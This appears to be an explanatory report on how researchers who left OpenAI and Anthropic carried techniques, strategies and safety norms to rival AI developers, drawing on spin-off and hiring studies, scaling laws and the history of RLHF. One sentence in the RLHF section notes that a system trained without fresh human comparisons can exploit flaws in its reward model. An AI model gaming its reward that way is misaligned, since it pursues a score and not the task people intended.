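# Researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic for rival AI developers, and what they carried with them

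## What is being compared, and why departures matter

Lilian Weng headed safety systems at OpenAI and rose to vice-president of research and safety before she left in November 2024, according to Fletcher and Khan's *Pathways to AGI* (2026). She then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a rival AI developer, with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In July 2026 she resigned, citing her health, and within days OpenAI confirmed that she was coming back, The Next Web reported in *She left the AI race over her health*.

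OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that train frontier models, general-purpose AI systems at or near the best available at the time. Both have said that they build these systems partly to make the arrival of powerful AI safer. One common way to judge whether that worked is to ask whether other developers, such as Elon Musk's xAI or Meta, behave worse. But former OpenAI staff helped start xAI and Thinking Machines Lab, Meta has also recruited from OpenAI, and a group of employees who left OpenAI together founded Anthropic. Anyone who compared safety practice at OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 would have found Weng's influence at both.

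### Why the two labs count as safety-motivated

In this report, a developer is "safety-motivated" if it justifies building frontier AI partly by claiming that its involvement makes the outcome safer. The term describes only that stated reason and isn't a judgment of the developer's conduct. A lab could believe the claim and be wrong, or make it for show.

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed OpenAI's founding announcement (2015), wrote that human-level AI could do society enormous damage if people built or used it wrongly. They thought that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and they hoped OpenAI would be that institution. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, republished the text the same day in Conn's *OpenAI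 Announced* (2015). In that copy, the founders wanted AI spread as broadly "as is possible safely," but the version on OpenAI's own site lacks the word "safely."

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have a useful effect on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It said policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company later added a research reason for working at the cutting edge, saying that its best safety work had come from its most capable models.

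Anthropic relies on that research argument much more heavily. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives it as a major reason for the company's existence. The company argued that some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level. It also argued that some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model learns to correct its own answers against a written list of principles. Anthropic expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models would produce convincing evidence of it. The company conceded that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

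Critics dispute the label for both companies. OpenAI has changed its mission statement six times in nine years and eventually removed the word "safely" (Gioino, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, 2026). Willison traced the cut to the 2024 revision, which left a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity (*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, 2026). The principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 also omit the promise to step aside for a safer project (Desmarais, *OpenAI just changed its principles*, 2026). In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman still writes that the company needs to make safe systems. He also expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is much looser than the Charter's because it doesn't specify what would trigger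 it or promise that OpenAI would stop competing.

The dispute over Anthropic intensified in November 2026. The day before the company sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, announced *The MisAnthropic Statement* in a press release headed *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors while it weakened its safety pledges. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 names within a week. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. One signatory of the statement, Igor Babuschkin, worked at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022 and co-founded xAI.

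Both companies still fit the definition because it depends on the reason they gave for building frontier AI. OpenAI fits mainly because of its founding statements.

### How the comparison works, and how it goes wrong

Whether a safety-motivated lab made things better depends on what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that, so people use a rival firm's conduct as a stand-in and credit the lab with the difference.

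Anthropic reasoned about rivals in a similar way in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules that tie safeguards to its models' dangerous capabilities. Under the earlier version, it had committed to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. It now argued that if one developer paused to add protections while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Anthropic was treating its rivals' conduct more or less as given. The software researcher Andy Matuschak had already criticized this gap in a note on Anthropic's earlier statement of its core views, objecting that the company never discussed how its actions would affect other labs or why they would pay attention to its safety work.

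Rivals might pay attention to the lab without hiring from it, for example by reading its papers or copying its policies. But hiring makes the problem much worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider grades firms' safety practice out of ten, and gives the lab 8 and a rival 6. The lab seems to have made a difference of two points. But suppose half of the rival's safety team learned the work at the lab, and the rival would have scored 3 without them. Three of its six points are then carry-over, the part of a rival's conduct that is due to people who came from the lab. The lab would have led a rival without those people by five points, so the simple comparison leaves out more than half of that margin. It also doesn't show that the lab improved the rival.

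Carry-over can just as easily make the lab look better than it is. Suppose the researchers who left used what they knew about training bigger models to turn a minor firm into a frontier developer that releases powerful systems with hardly any tests. The lab looks admirable by comparison, and its defenders can cite the rival as an example of what the world would be like without a careful lab. But without the lab, the rival might have taken years longer to reach the frontier, in which case the lab helped create some of the danger it is supposed to guard against.

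Departures also change the lab that people leave. Fletcher and Khan think that safety-minded researchers have tended to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new firms, while commercially minded ones stayed or came back. If so, a comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic partly reflects who went where. Jan Leike fits the pattern. He left OpenAI in May 2024, said publicly that its safety culture had not kept pace with its products, and joined Anthropic. Weng fits it badly, because she went back to OpenAI, and the Chinese outlet Huxiu, in *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI* (2026), found that she had first left to explore something new, not over a clash of beliefs.

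It is also unclear where these researchers learned the ideas they carried. Fletcher and Khan call Google Brain, Google's former AI research group, the training ground from which OpenAI drew much of its talent. Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah all worked there before OpenAI, and Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. Without OpenAI, some of the same people might have spread some of the same ideas from Google. What would have happened without OpenAI is therefore a different question from what would have happened if a particular researcher had stayed put, and evidence about one doesn't settle the other.

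### What a person can carry

Which way the comparison errs depends on what the people brought with them, and it helps to separate techniques, strategies and norms.

A technique is a way of building or training models. In 2019 several future founders of Anthropic, then at OpenAI, worked out scaling laws, which let developers predict how much a model will improve as they increase its size and training data. Partly because of that result, the group then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Fletcher and Khan note that the same work became the basis of Anthropic's plans for larger models. Rivals could also learn such techniques without hiring anyone, because OpenAI was publishing most of its research at the time.

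A strategy is a firm's choice of what to build, when to release it and to whom. OpenAI's best-known strategy is iterative deployment, releasing each more capable system in turn so that society has time to adjust. Altman writes that the company adopted it after worrying about releasing its early model GPT-2, a worry he now considers needless. A researcher who believes in iterative deployment will presumably argue for early release at the next firm. Former colleagues can also choose to delay release. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research, and began deploying it only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

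A norm is a practice that staff treat as expected. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy like its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. Someone who has worked under such a policy may ask a new employer where its version is. Norms can also spread or weaken by example. GovAI's analysts hoped that other companies would adopt the new parts of Anthropic's 2026 policy, but worried that some would use the rewrite as an excuse to loosen their own commitments.

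The mix of techniques and caution that researchers bring to a rival matters more than the number who move. A rival that gains techniques from a lab's former staff but none of their caution becomes more capable without becoming safer. Fletcher and Khan see something like this at xAI. They found no sign of systematic safety research in the development of its model Grok, even though xAI had co-founders who had worked at OpenAI.

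Founding a firm also differs from joining one. Founders choose the strategy and hire the first staff, and they have no existing habits to overcome. Thinking Machines Lab began with 20 former OpenAI employees, enough to bring whole ways of working with them. A researcher who joins Meta or Google enters a company with its own managers and release process. A new technique may be welcome there immediately, but a norm needs the cooperation of colleagues and superiors. A shared norm is therefore better evidence of carry-over at a spin-off (a firm started by former employees of another firm in the industry) than at a big company that hired a few people. It is still weak evidence if half the industry had already adopted the norm.

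### The main departures

Most of these dates come from Fletcher and Khan. The dates of Sutskever's exit and the start of Thinking Machines Lab come from Sherwood News' *OpenAI alumni startups take shape*. Kahn and Goldman's *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (2026) covers the returns of January 2026.

- February 2018: Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, leaves its board.
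- December 2020 to February 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and other senior staff leave OpenAI and found Anthropic.
- May 2023: Kyle Kosic of OpenAI and Igor Babuschkin, formerly of OpenAI, become co-founders of Musk's xAI.
- May 2024: Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, leaves, and a month later announces Safe Superintelligence.
- May 2024: Leike leaves OpenAI and later joins Anthropic; Kosic returns to OpenAI from xAI.
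- August 2024: John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, leaves for Anthropic and stays about five months.
- September 2024: Murati leaves OpenAI, and Weng follows in November.
- February 2025: Murati announces Thinking Machines Lab, with Schulman as chief scientist.
- 2025: Safe Superintelligence loses its chief executive to Meta.
- January 2026: Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz return to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab.
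- July 2026: Weng returns to OpenAI.

The returns further complicate the comparison, because people who go back can bring a rival's methods with them. Safe Superintelligence is also an awkward comparator, because Sutskever gave it a safety purpose of its own. Even if nobody there had ever worked at OpenAI, it could not show how a firm without such a purpose behaves.

### One connected industry

In August 2026, the week after Weng's resignation, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* described frontier AI as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem rather than a collection of isolated rivals". The companies compete hard for customers and staff, but they also invest in one another, buy one another's services, rent from the same cloud providers and hire from the same small pool of researchers. Two well-known scientists left Google that summer, Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate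 John Jumper for Anthropic.

Fletcher and Khan mapped the network as a graph of about 60 people and 40 organisations, and OpenAI came out at the centre. They treat the moves as a way knowledge passed between firms. The graph is good evidence of contact but much weaker evidence of what knowledge passed between them. They picked people in leading roles, and the links include investments and research collaborations as well as jobs.

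A cleaner comparison would be with a frontier developer that has few ties to OpenAI or Anthropic. Fletcher and Khan offer Mistral AI as a partial example. They describe this European firm, whose three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023, as more open with its models and more economical with computing power. But they can't tell whether Mistral is following a different path or the usual one with less money. Firms independent of OpenAI also tend to differ from it in other ways, any of which could explain how they behave.

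## What employees take with them when they change firms

Researchers were measuring what employees carry between firms long before OpenAI existed. They usually start from tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and so moves mostly with the people who have it. A team that publishes a paper on how it trained a model may well leave out the failed runs from which it learned which settings to avoid. Someone who saw those runs can keep a new employer from repeating them.

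### Recruits and their old ideas

Economists can use patents to trace how knowledge moves between firms, because each patent names its inventors and cites earlier inventions. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied the patents of engineers who left American firms for firms abroad. A hiring firm was more likely to gain knowledge from the engineer's old employer if the hiring firm was less tied to its own past work. It also learned more when the engineer's expertise was far from its own, and when the engineer worked outside its core technology.

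If AI works the same way, a new firm or a latecomer to language models has more to gain from hiring an OpenAI researcher than Anthropic does, because Anthropic's founders brought much of the same expertise from OpenAI. Researchers should therefore carry over the most techniques to the firms that started furthest behind.

It is hard to tell how much a firm learns from the inventors it hires, because it may hire them to work on ideas it was already interested in and might have used anyway. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) tries to separate the effect of hiring from this earlier interest. It pairs each patent by an inventor who later moved with a similar patent from the same year and technology class, then compares how often the hiring firm cited each one before and after the move. The hiring firms were already citing their future recruits' patents more than the matched ones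 before the move, so a study that looked only at the years afterwards would have overstated the effect of hiring.

After subtracting that head start, Singh and Agrawal estimated that hiring an inventor roughly tripled the firm's use of the inventor's earlier ideas, an increase of about 202%. The average rose from only 0.014 to about 0.04 citations per patent per year. Almost half of the increase came from recruits citing their own earlier work, and only a third came from people at the firm other than the recruits and their collaborators. They expected the recruit's share to shrink as colleagues learned the ideas, but it stayed steady.

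This matters a lot for AI, where researchers often return to firms they left. If a recruit's knowledge mostly stays with the recruit, then Thinking Machines Lab lost some of what it had gained from OpenAI when Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz went back. A rival's conduct in 2025 might then reflect more of what its recruits brought than its conduct in 2026 does. The estimate is only suggestive, because Singh and Agrawal acknowledge that their method doesn't fully establish cause, which would take near-random assignment of inventors to firms. People who move also differ from those who stay. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that the quality of their work was one factor in whether they left.

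### Founders carry more than recruits

Knowledge seems to transfer better when employees start a firm than when they join one. The best-known evidence comes from *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004), which followed the computer disk drive industry from 1977 to 1997. Of the firms that entered the industry in those years, 40 were spin-offs whose founders had worked for an existing drive maker the year before.

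They scored each firm's technology by how much data its drives could store per square inch, compared with the best drive of the same size on the market. A firm that matched the best drive scored 1. They also scored how often a firm sold a new size of drive within a year after that size first appeared. Then they checked whether the parent firm's scores just before the split predicted the spin-off's scores over its lifetime.

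Spin-offs did resemble their parents, but the technical link was modest. When a parent scored half a point higher on technology, its spin-off tended to score about 0.075 higher. The result for getting to market early looks more striking. Of the spin-offs from pioneering parents, 33% were pioneers themselves, compared with 6.8% of those from other parents. Being early to market is the closest thing in the study to a strategy in the sense used here. The result suggests that founders who learned the business at a firm that released products early tended to release early too, though the study can't rule out that people who like moving fast had already chosen fast-moving employers.

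Agarwal and colleagues offer several reasons why founders should be better than recruits at bringing knowledge to a new firm. A founder sees the whole firm and can turn a habit into a rule for everyone. Founders also gain when the whole company learns what they know, whereas an employee may be more valuable as the only person who knows it. Founders also tend to arrive in groups. The disk-drive spin-offs averaged about 2.5 founders who had worked at existing firms, far fewer than the number of former OpenAI staff who started Thinking Machines Lab. These reasons are plausible, but the researchers inferred the advantage by comparing spin-offs with other new entrants, not by tracking individual recruits.

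Ganco (2013) gives their view some support, finding that complex knowledge spreads poorly to rival firms through hiring but may still reach start-ups founded by former employees. Training a frontier model surely counts as complex. It involves data, hardware, software and many judgment calls that depend on one another, and one recruit rarely knows all of it. So a big company that hires a few researchers from OpenAI may get less of OpenAI's technique than the same researchers would take to a firm of their own.

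Spin-offs also often reject part of what they inherit. In the disk drive industry, the firms most likely to produce spin-offs were good at inventing or at reaching the market early, but not both. Their employees could see an opportunity that the company was ignoring. The founders of Conner Peripherals, for example, were disaffected employees of Seagate and Miniscribe, the two largest makers of 5.25-inch drives, which had developed a 3.5-inch drive and decided not to sell it.

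The economist Steven Klepper wrote about the "Fairchildren", the many firms that came out of Fairchild Semiconductor. Disagreement is central to his account of spin-offs, in which people often leave to found a firm because they can't persuade their employer to back an idea they believe in.

Labs are harder to compare when one grew out of a dispute at another. The spin-off may use its parent's techniques but adopt the opposite strategy, partly because its founders objected to what they saw there. An outsider who sees the two firms behaving differently might wrongly treat the second as independent of the first. If researchers leave a lab because they find it careless, their new firm's caution is partly a result of the old lab's existence, though the old lab deserves little praise for it.

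### Habits and missions

*A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) is a better source on norms than disk-drive densities, which don't measure them. It covers the fifty years from 1946 and traces where the founders of Silicon Valley law firms had worked before. Phillips was interested in routines, such as how a firm divides up work, pays people and settles disputes. Founders who bring routines with them don't have to invent all of these while also looking for clients.

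Phillips found that firms were more likely to survive if their founders had come from another firm in the industry, and that the firms those founders left became more likely to fail. But firms whose founders came from failing firms did worse, which fits his argument that founders carry bad routines as well as good ones.

Phillips measured survival, however, not the routines themselves. Lawyers who leave a firm may take clients and a reputation with them, which could explain much of the pattern, and a failing firm has fewer clients to take. It is harder to explain in this way why offshoots with several parents did worse than offshoots with one. If contacts were all that mattered, having more parents should have helped. The result fits Phillips's earlier reasoning that founders from different firms would have to negotiate whose way of doing things to adopt.

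This suggests looking for inherited norms first at AI firms whose founders all came from the same lab. Founders from several labs may agree quickly on how to train a model but have no shared idea of how much testing to do before release.

Kraatz and Moore (2002) came closer to observing a change of values. They studied American liberal arts colleges and argued that presidents who moved between colleges helped to shift their new colleges' missions from the traditional liberal arts towards professional programs. A college's sense of its purpose is at least as deep-rooted as a software company's release process, which suggests that safety norms may also spread when people change employers. But the colleges moved away from their traditional mission, and researchers could just as well bring a commercial outlook to a lab that began with a safety mission.

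A college president also has far more power than most researchers who change labs. A new head of safety at an AI developer falls between the two, and can run a team the way their old lab did but usually can't decide alone whether to release a model. So the study's evidence that people bring norms with them applies mainly to those who take charge at their new employer.

### Why staff in California can leave for a rival

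All of this depends on employees being free to join a rival. In many American states, an employer can ask staff to sign a non-compete agreement, which bars them from joining or starting a competitor for some time after they leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, treats these agreements as void with few exceptions, so a researcher can resign from one lab and join its closest rival within days.

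The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-competes helps explain Silicon Valley's success. He compared the region with the technology firms along Route 128 near Boston, where Massachusetts courts did enforce non-competes. Any one company would like to keep its own staff from leaving while hiring freely from others, but under California's ban no company could do this. Each firm lost some secrets but could learn from other firms' former employees, and Gilson thought the region as a whole gained.

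People in the valley changed employers often. In a passage that Singh and Agrawal quote, the regional economist AnnaLee Saxenian put staff turnover at local electronics firms in the 1970s above 35% a year, and as high as 59% at small ones. Companies that sued departing employees got slow or inconclusive results, and most came to accept turnover as a normal part of doing business there. Later research linked the ban to greater mobility among the valley's computer workers. It's harder to show that the ban caused the region's growth, since Silicon Valley differed from Boston in many other ways.

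Employees who leave for a rival may take their general skill and experience, but trade-secret law forbids them to take or use information that is valuable because it is secret and that their employer has made reasonable efforts to protect. For an AI developer, this could include source code, a model's trained parameters, or an unpublished training method.

It is hard to separate an employer's secrets from an employee's skills. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that legal rights can only partly stop knowledge from spreading when staff change jobs, because an item of information is hard to define precisely. Abiri (2025) makes much the same point about AI in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may limit the disclosure of specific information but don't stop researchers from taking expertise and methods to new employers. It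 is much harder to catch a researcher who remembers that an approach never worked and quietly steers a new team away from it than one who illegally copies a file. AI developers have since taken disputes of this kind to court.

The law therefore mainly restricts which techniques employees can take with them. Nobody owns the belief that a company should test a model before releasing it, and a lab that publishes its safety framework can't call the framework a secret. If a lab's former staff join a rival and the lab's norms don't follow, a more likely explanation than trade-secret law is that the new employer didn't want those norms or the staff didn't hold them strongly.

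### What AI recruits are worth to the firms that hire them

In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) tested whether companies benefit from other firms' AI investments by hiring AI workers. They used more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023, collected by the data company Revelio Labs, to map moves among more than 16,000 American companies. They counted about 1.2 million people, or 0.2% of the total, as AI workers because their job titles or descriptions contained terms such as "machine learning".

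For each of 3,502 listed companies, they worked out how AI-heavy the firms it recruited from were, and called this the company's AI pool. Suppose a company gets three-quarters of its AI recruits from a firm where 4% of the staff work on AI, and the rest from a firm where almost nobody does. Its AI pool is then about 3%. They used the pool to help explain the company's sales, alongside the ordinary inputs to production:

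log(sales) = a·log(materials) + b·log(capital) + c·log(other staff) + d·log(AI staff) + e·log(AI pool) + controls

Here *e* measures the spillover, the extra sales associated with recruiting from AI-heavy firms after accounting for how many AI workers the company has. Its estimated value is 0.005, which means that a company whose AI pool was twice as large had about 0.35% more sales from the same inputs.

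The contribution is small in absolute terms. Wang and colleagues put it at about 0.5%, compared with the 2 to 3% that earlier studies found for information technology (IT) staff in general. Their finding that AI spillovers are two to three times larger than those of other IT depends on adjusting for the size of each workforce. AI workers were about 0.2% of all staff and IT workers about 2%, so dividing each group's contribution by its share of staff gives 2.5 for AI and between 1 and 1.5 for IT.

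In a calculation that included both kinds of recruit, the AI figure fell to 0.002 and the figure for other IT staff was 0.005. The gain per worker would still be larger for AI hires. But a company did not gain more in total from its AI hires than from its other IT hires, although "two to three times larger" might suggest that it did.

The gains were concentrated among companies that hired from "flat and lean" firms, which have few layers of management for their size and often run quick experiments. Once Wang and colleagues accounted for these traits, recruiting from an AI-heavy firm had no clear benefit of its own. They think flat and lean firms produce generalists, and found that recruits from them had held more roles at once and got larger pay rises when they moved.

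Applying this to OpenAI requires care because the measure of flatness divides a firm's staff by its number of management levels, with at most 12 levels. A giant corporation can therefore look flatter than a small research lab. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels scores 10,000, while a lab with 500 employees and five levels scores 100. In the analysis that included both traits, only flatness still mattered, so the result may partly reflect the advantages of hiring from large firms.

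Good recruits may prefer firms that are already doing well, and well-run firms may be better at picking them. Wang and colleagues compared companies within the same industry but didn't compare each company with its own past, so a firm that was better managed throughout could look as if it had gained from its recruits. To address this, they used differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes, which should affect who is free to move without depending on how good the hiring firm is. The effect remained positive, which makes a real spillover more likely but isn't decisive, because those laws affect the movement of other staff as well as AI workers.

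### Where AI staff have gone

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to map how AI staff moved between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. AI recruits became more concentrated in a small share of firms. The 10% of firms that attracted the most took 55.8% of all AI recruits in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every firm gets the same number and approaches 1 when one firm gets nearly all, rose from 0.602 to 0.785.

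Even so, AI hiring in 2022 was less concentrated than other hiring, where the top tenth took about 83%. The leading firms also changed more often. In the United States, 72.6% of the firms at the center of the AI network were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% for other kinds of work. New firms could therefore become leading ones, even while a small group took most of the recruits. That concentration is a mild problem for anyone looking for an independent comparator, because more of the people who build AI were passing through the same few employers.

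Li and colleagues then tested whether a firm's place in the network was linked to its enterprise value (roughly what it would cost to buy the whole business, including its debts) and earnings. They scored a firm highly if it recruited from firms that were themselves central, and compared each firm with itself over time. A rise of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a 2.3% higher enterprise value the next year. They adjusted for the firm's assets and how many AI and other staff it had, so firm size alone doesn't explain the result. The same rise was associated with 1.3% higher earnings, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

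Li and colleagues also matched firms that rose sharply in the network with similar firms that hadn't. The two groups had been on similar paths before the rise, but afterwards the firms that rose were worth about 10% more than their matches. This is better evidence than the yearly comparison because it accounts for firms that were already visibly rising. It doesn't account for prospects that only insiders and investors could see. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a firm with a promising future may attract talent and investors at the same time. Investors may also bid up a company because it has hired famous people, before those people have passed on any knowledge.

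Neither dataset has much information about the rivals that matter most here. Li and colleagues included only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Wang and colleagues' data can include private firms like these as places that people left, but not as places that gained from hiring them. The records also stop in 2022 and 2023, before Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab existed and before Meta's large offers to researchers in 2025.

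Job records also can't show which norms employees bring to a new firm. This data counts both a researcher who persuades a new employer to test its models for dangerous abilities and one who persuades it to stop such tests as AI workers who changed firms. If the company's sales then go up, both count as successful spillovers.

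## OpenAI's first spin-offs and the founding of Anthropic, 2017 to 2022

Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor at Berkeley, was one of the first researchers to leave OpenAI and start a company. In 2017 he co-founded Covariant, which developed AI for warehouse robots. David Luan ran research and engineering at OpenAI for three years, then led Google's work on large language models, and co-founded Adept in 2022. Adept built agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in other software.

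In 2024 Amazon absorbed much of both firms without buying either. Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reported that Amazon hired Luan, four other Adept co-founders and some of their staff, and licensed Adept's technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Covariant. In December Amazon opened a research lab in San Francisco under Luan, built around several dozen people from Adept. A year later, it put Abbeel in charge of the team that builds the base model for its other AI systems.

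Luan left Amazon in 2026. By then, GeekWire found, four of the five Adept co-founders who had joined the company had left, two of them for Meta. Amazon later closed the San Francisco site, but its frontier model research continued under Abbeel, according to GeekWire. On December 1, 2026, that research group released Ergo, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo completed 65% of a private set of software tasks, compared with 81% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

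So Amazon, which seems unconnected to the firms that grew out of OpenAI, has had two former OpenAI researchers in senior AI posts. But OpenAI's influence on Amazon's models is probably slight. Abbeel was a well-known researcher before he joined OpenAI, and Luan had worked at Google in between. Rohit Prasad, who came from Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, had already overseen twelve Amazon models before Abbeel took over the base model. Luan claimed that Adept's people and technology "now drive computer-use efforts at every major lab", but he was announcing his next venture when he said so. OpenAI's link to Anthropic is much stronger.

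### Who left to found Anthropic, and why

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. OpenAI (2020) credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the company's research direction alongside Ilya Sutskever. It said "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project with him.

That project became Anthropic in early 2021. Its co-founders included Amodei's sister Daniela, who had overseen safety and policy at OpenAI, and Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's lead author. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the work on scaling laws, were also co-founders, as were Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy team, and Chris Olah, who had led its research into what happens inside neural networks. Fletcher and Khan also name Ben Mann, an OpenAI engineer, as a co-founder.

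OpenAI's notice described the parting as friendly and said the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman looked forward to years of collaboration, and Amodei told his coworkers that they all had the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence. But OpenAI was moving towards products just as a group that wanted fewer of them was leaving. It had launched its first commercial product earlier that year, and in the same notice it announced that it would bring research, product and safety closer together and gave Mira Murati a job covering research, products and partnerships.

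Other accounts give the disagreement more weight. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* traces Anthropic's founding to disputes over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied that the group had left because of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

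These accounts don't really conflict, since farewell notices usually leave out disagreements. An interview with the head of a competing company isn't a neutral record of events four years earlier, either. But if the founders did leave because they wanted more caution, any later difference between the two labs is partly a result of who left.

### Scaling laws

The first technique that links OpenAI to Anthropic is the scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model's performance depends on its size, its training data and the computing power spent on it. Their measure was the loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. They trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The loss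 fell along a smooth curve:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here *L* is the loss and *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into a form the model can use. *N_c* is a constant, about 88 trillion. The formula applies when a model has plenty of data and trains for long enough. It is a power law, meaning that the loss depends on the size raised to a fixed power. That power is small, so each doubling of a model's size lowers its loss by only about 5%.

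The formula let a lab predict the loss of a model larger than any in the experiments. For the largest model tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, dividing 88 trillion by 1.5 billion gives about 58,700, and raising that to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the division gives about 503, and the predicted loss is 1.60. A model with a loss of 2.30 is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens, while a loss of 1.60 corresponds to choosing among about five.

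A lab could therefore estimate the benefit of a model more than 100 times larger before paying for it. But 1.60 isn't a forecast of GPT-3's actual score, because GPT-3 was trained on a different mix of text and the constant depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They expected the laws to stop holding at around a trillion parameters, though they thought that figure could be off by a factor of ten either way.

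They also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training data. With ten times the computing power, they recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 researchers at Google's DeepMind found that the advice called for too little data, and that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

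Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and Tom Henighan, five of the ten people who wrote the paper, are also credited on Anthropic's first major paper on AI assistants. Kaplan and McCandlish had led the scaling research and Amodei had guided it, so Anthropic had the people who designed the experiments. The other five had built software or collected text for the project, and many of those who built the tools stayed at OpenAI.

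The Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), clearly shows the influence of the earlier work. Askell, Bai and colleagues trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the last, and kept the models' proportions fixed. They then tested their safety methods across these sizes to see which improved with scale. They also left out the same parameters as Kaplan and colleagues when counting model size.

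Any competent lab could have copied that convention from the published paper, so it is weak evidence that the founders brought anything private with them. Anthropic's speed is stronger evidence, because the company had a working 52-billion-parameter model within a year of its founding. The scaling paper doesn't explain how to keep a training run of that size from failing, but someone who had helped train GPT-3 would know a good deal about it.

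Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already found power laws relating performance to data in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues cited their work. But by 2021 Anthropic's founders, unlike most others, had spent a great deal of money relying on such a law and had seen it hold. The most important thing they took from OpenAI may have been a willingness to bet that larger models would keep getting better.

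### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The second technique has more complicated origins. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Someone normally has to write a formula for the reward, which is hard for a task like "be helpful". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed how a system could learn the reward from people's choices instead.

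They worked with video games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the system's behavior, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate neural network, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices. The system then practiced earning high scores from the reward model, its new behavior supplied new clips, and the cycle repeated. Without new comparisons during training, the system could find and exploit flaws in the reward model.

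The reward model gives each clip a total score. If these scores are r1 and r2, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is:

P = e^r1 / (e^r1 + e^r2)

If two options have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%, and a one-point lead raises an option's chance to about 73%. When people's choices don't match these predictions, training adjusts the scores. The researchers used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be very hard to define with a formula.

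Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI. Of their four co-authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind, and the fourth was Brown. Researchers at both labs therefore understood the method from the beginning, and it built on several years of earlier research by others. Christiano, its lead inventor, left OpenAI in January 2021, about a month after Amodei's exit became public. He started a nonprofit research group and did not join Anthropic as an employee in those years, so Anthropic had to develop the method without him.

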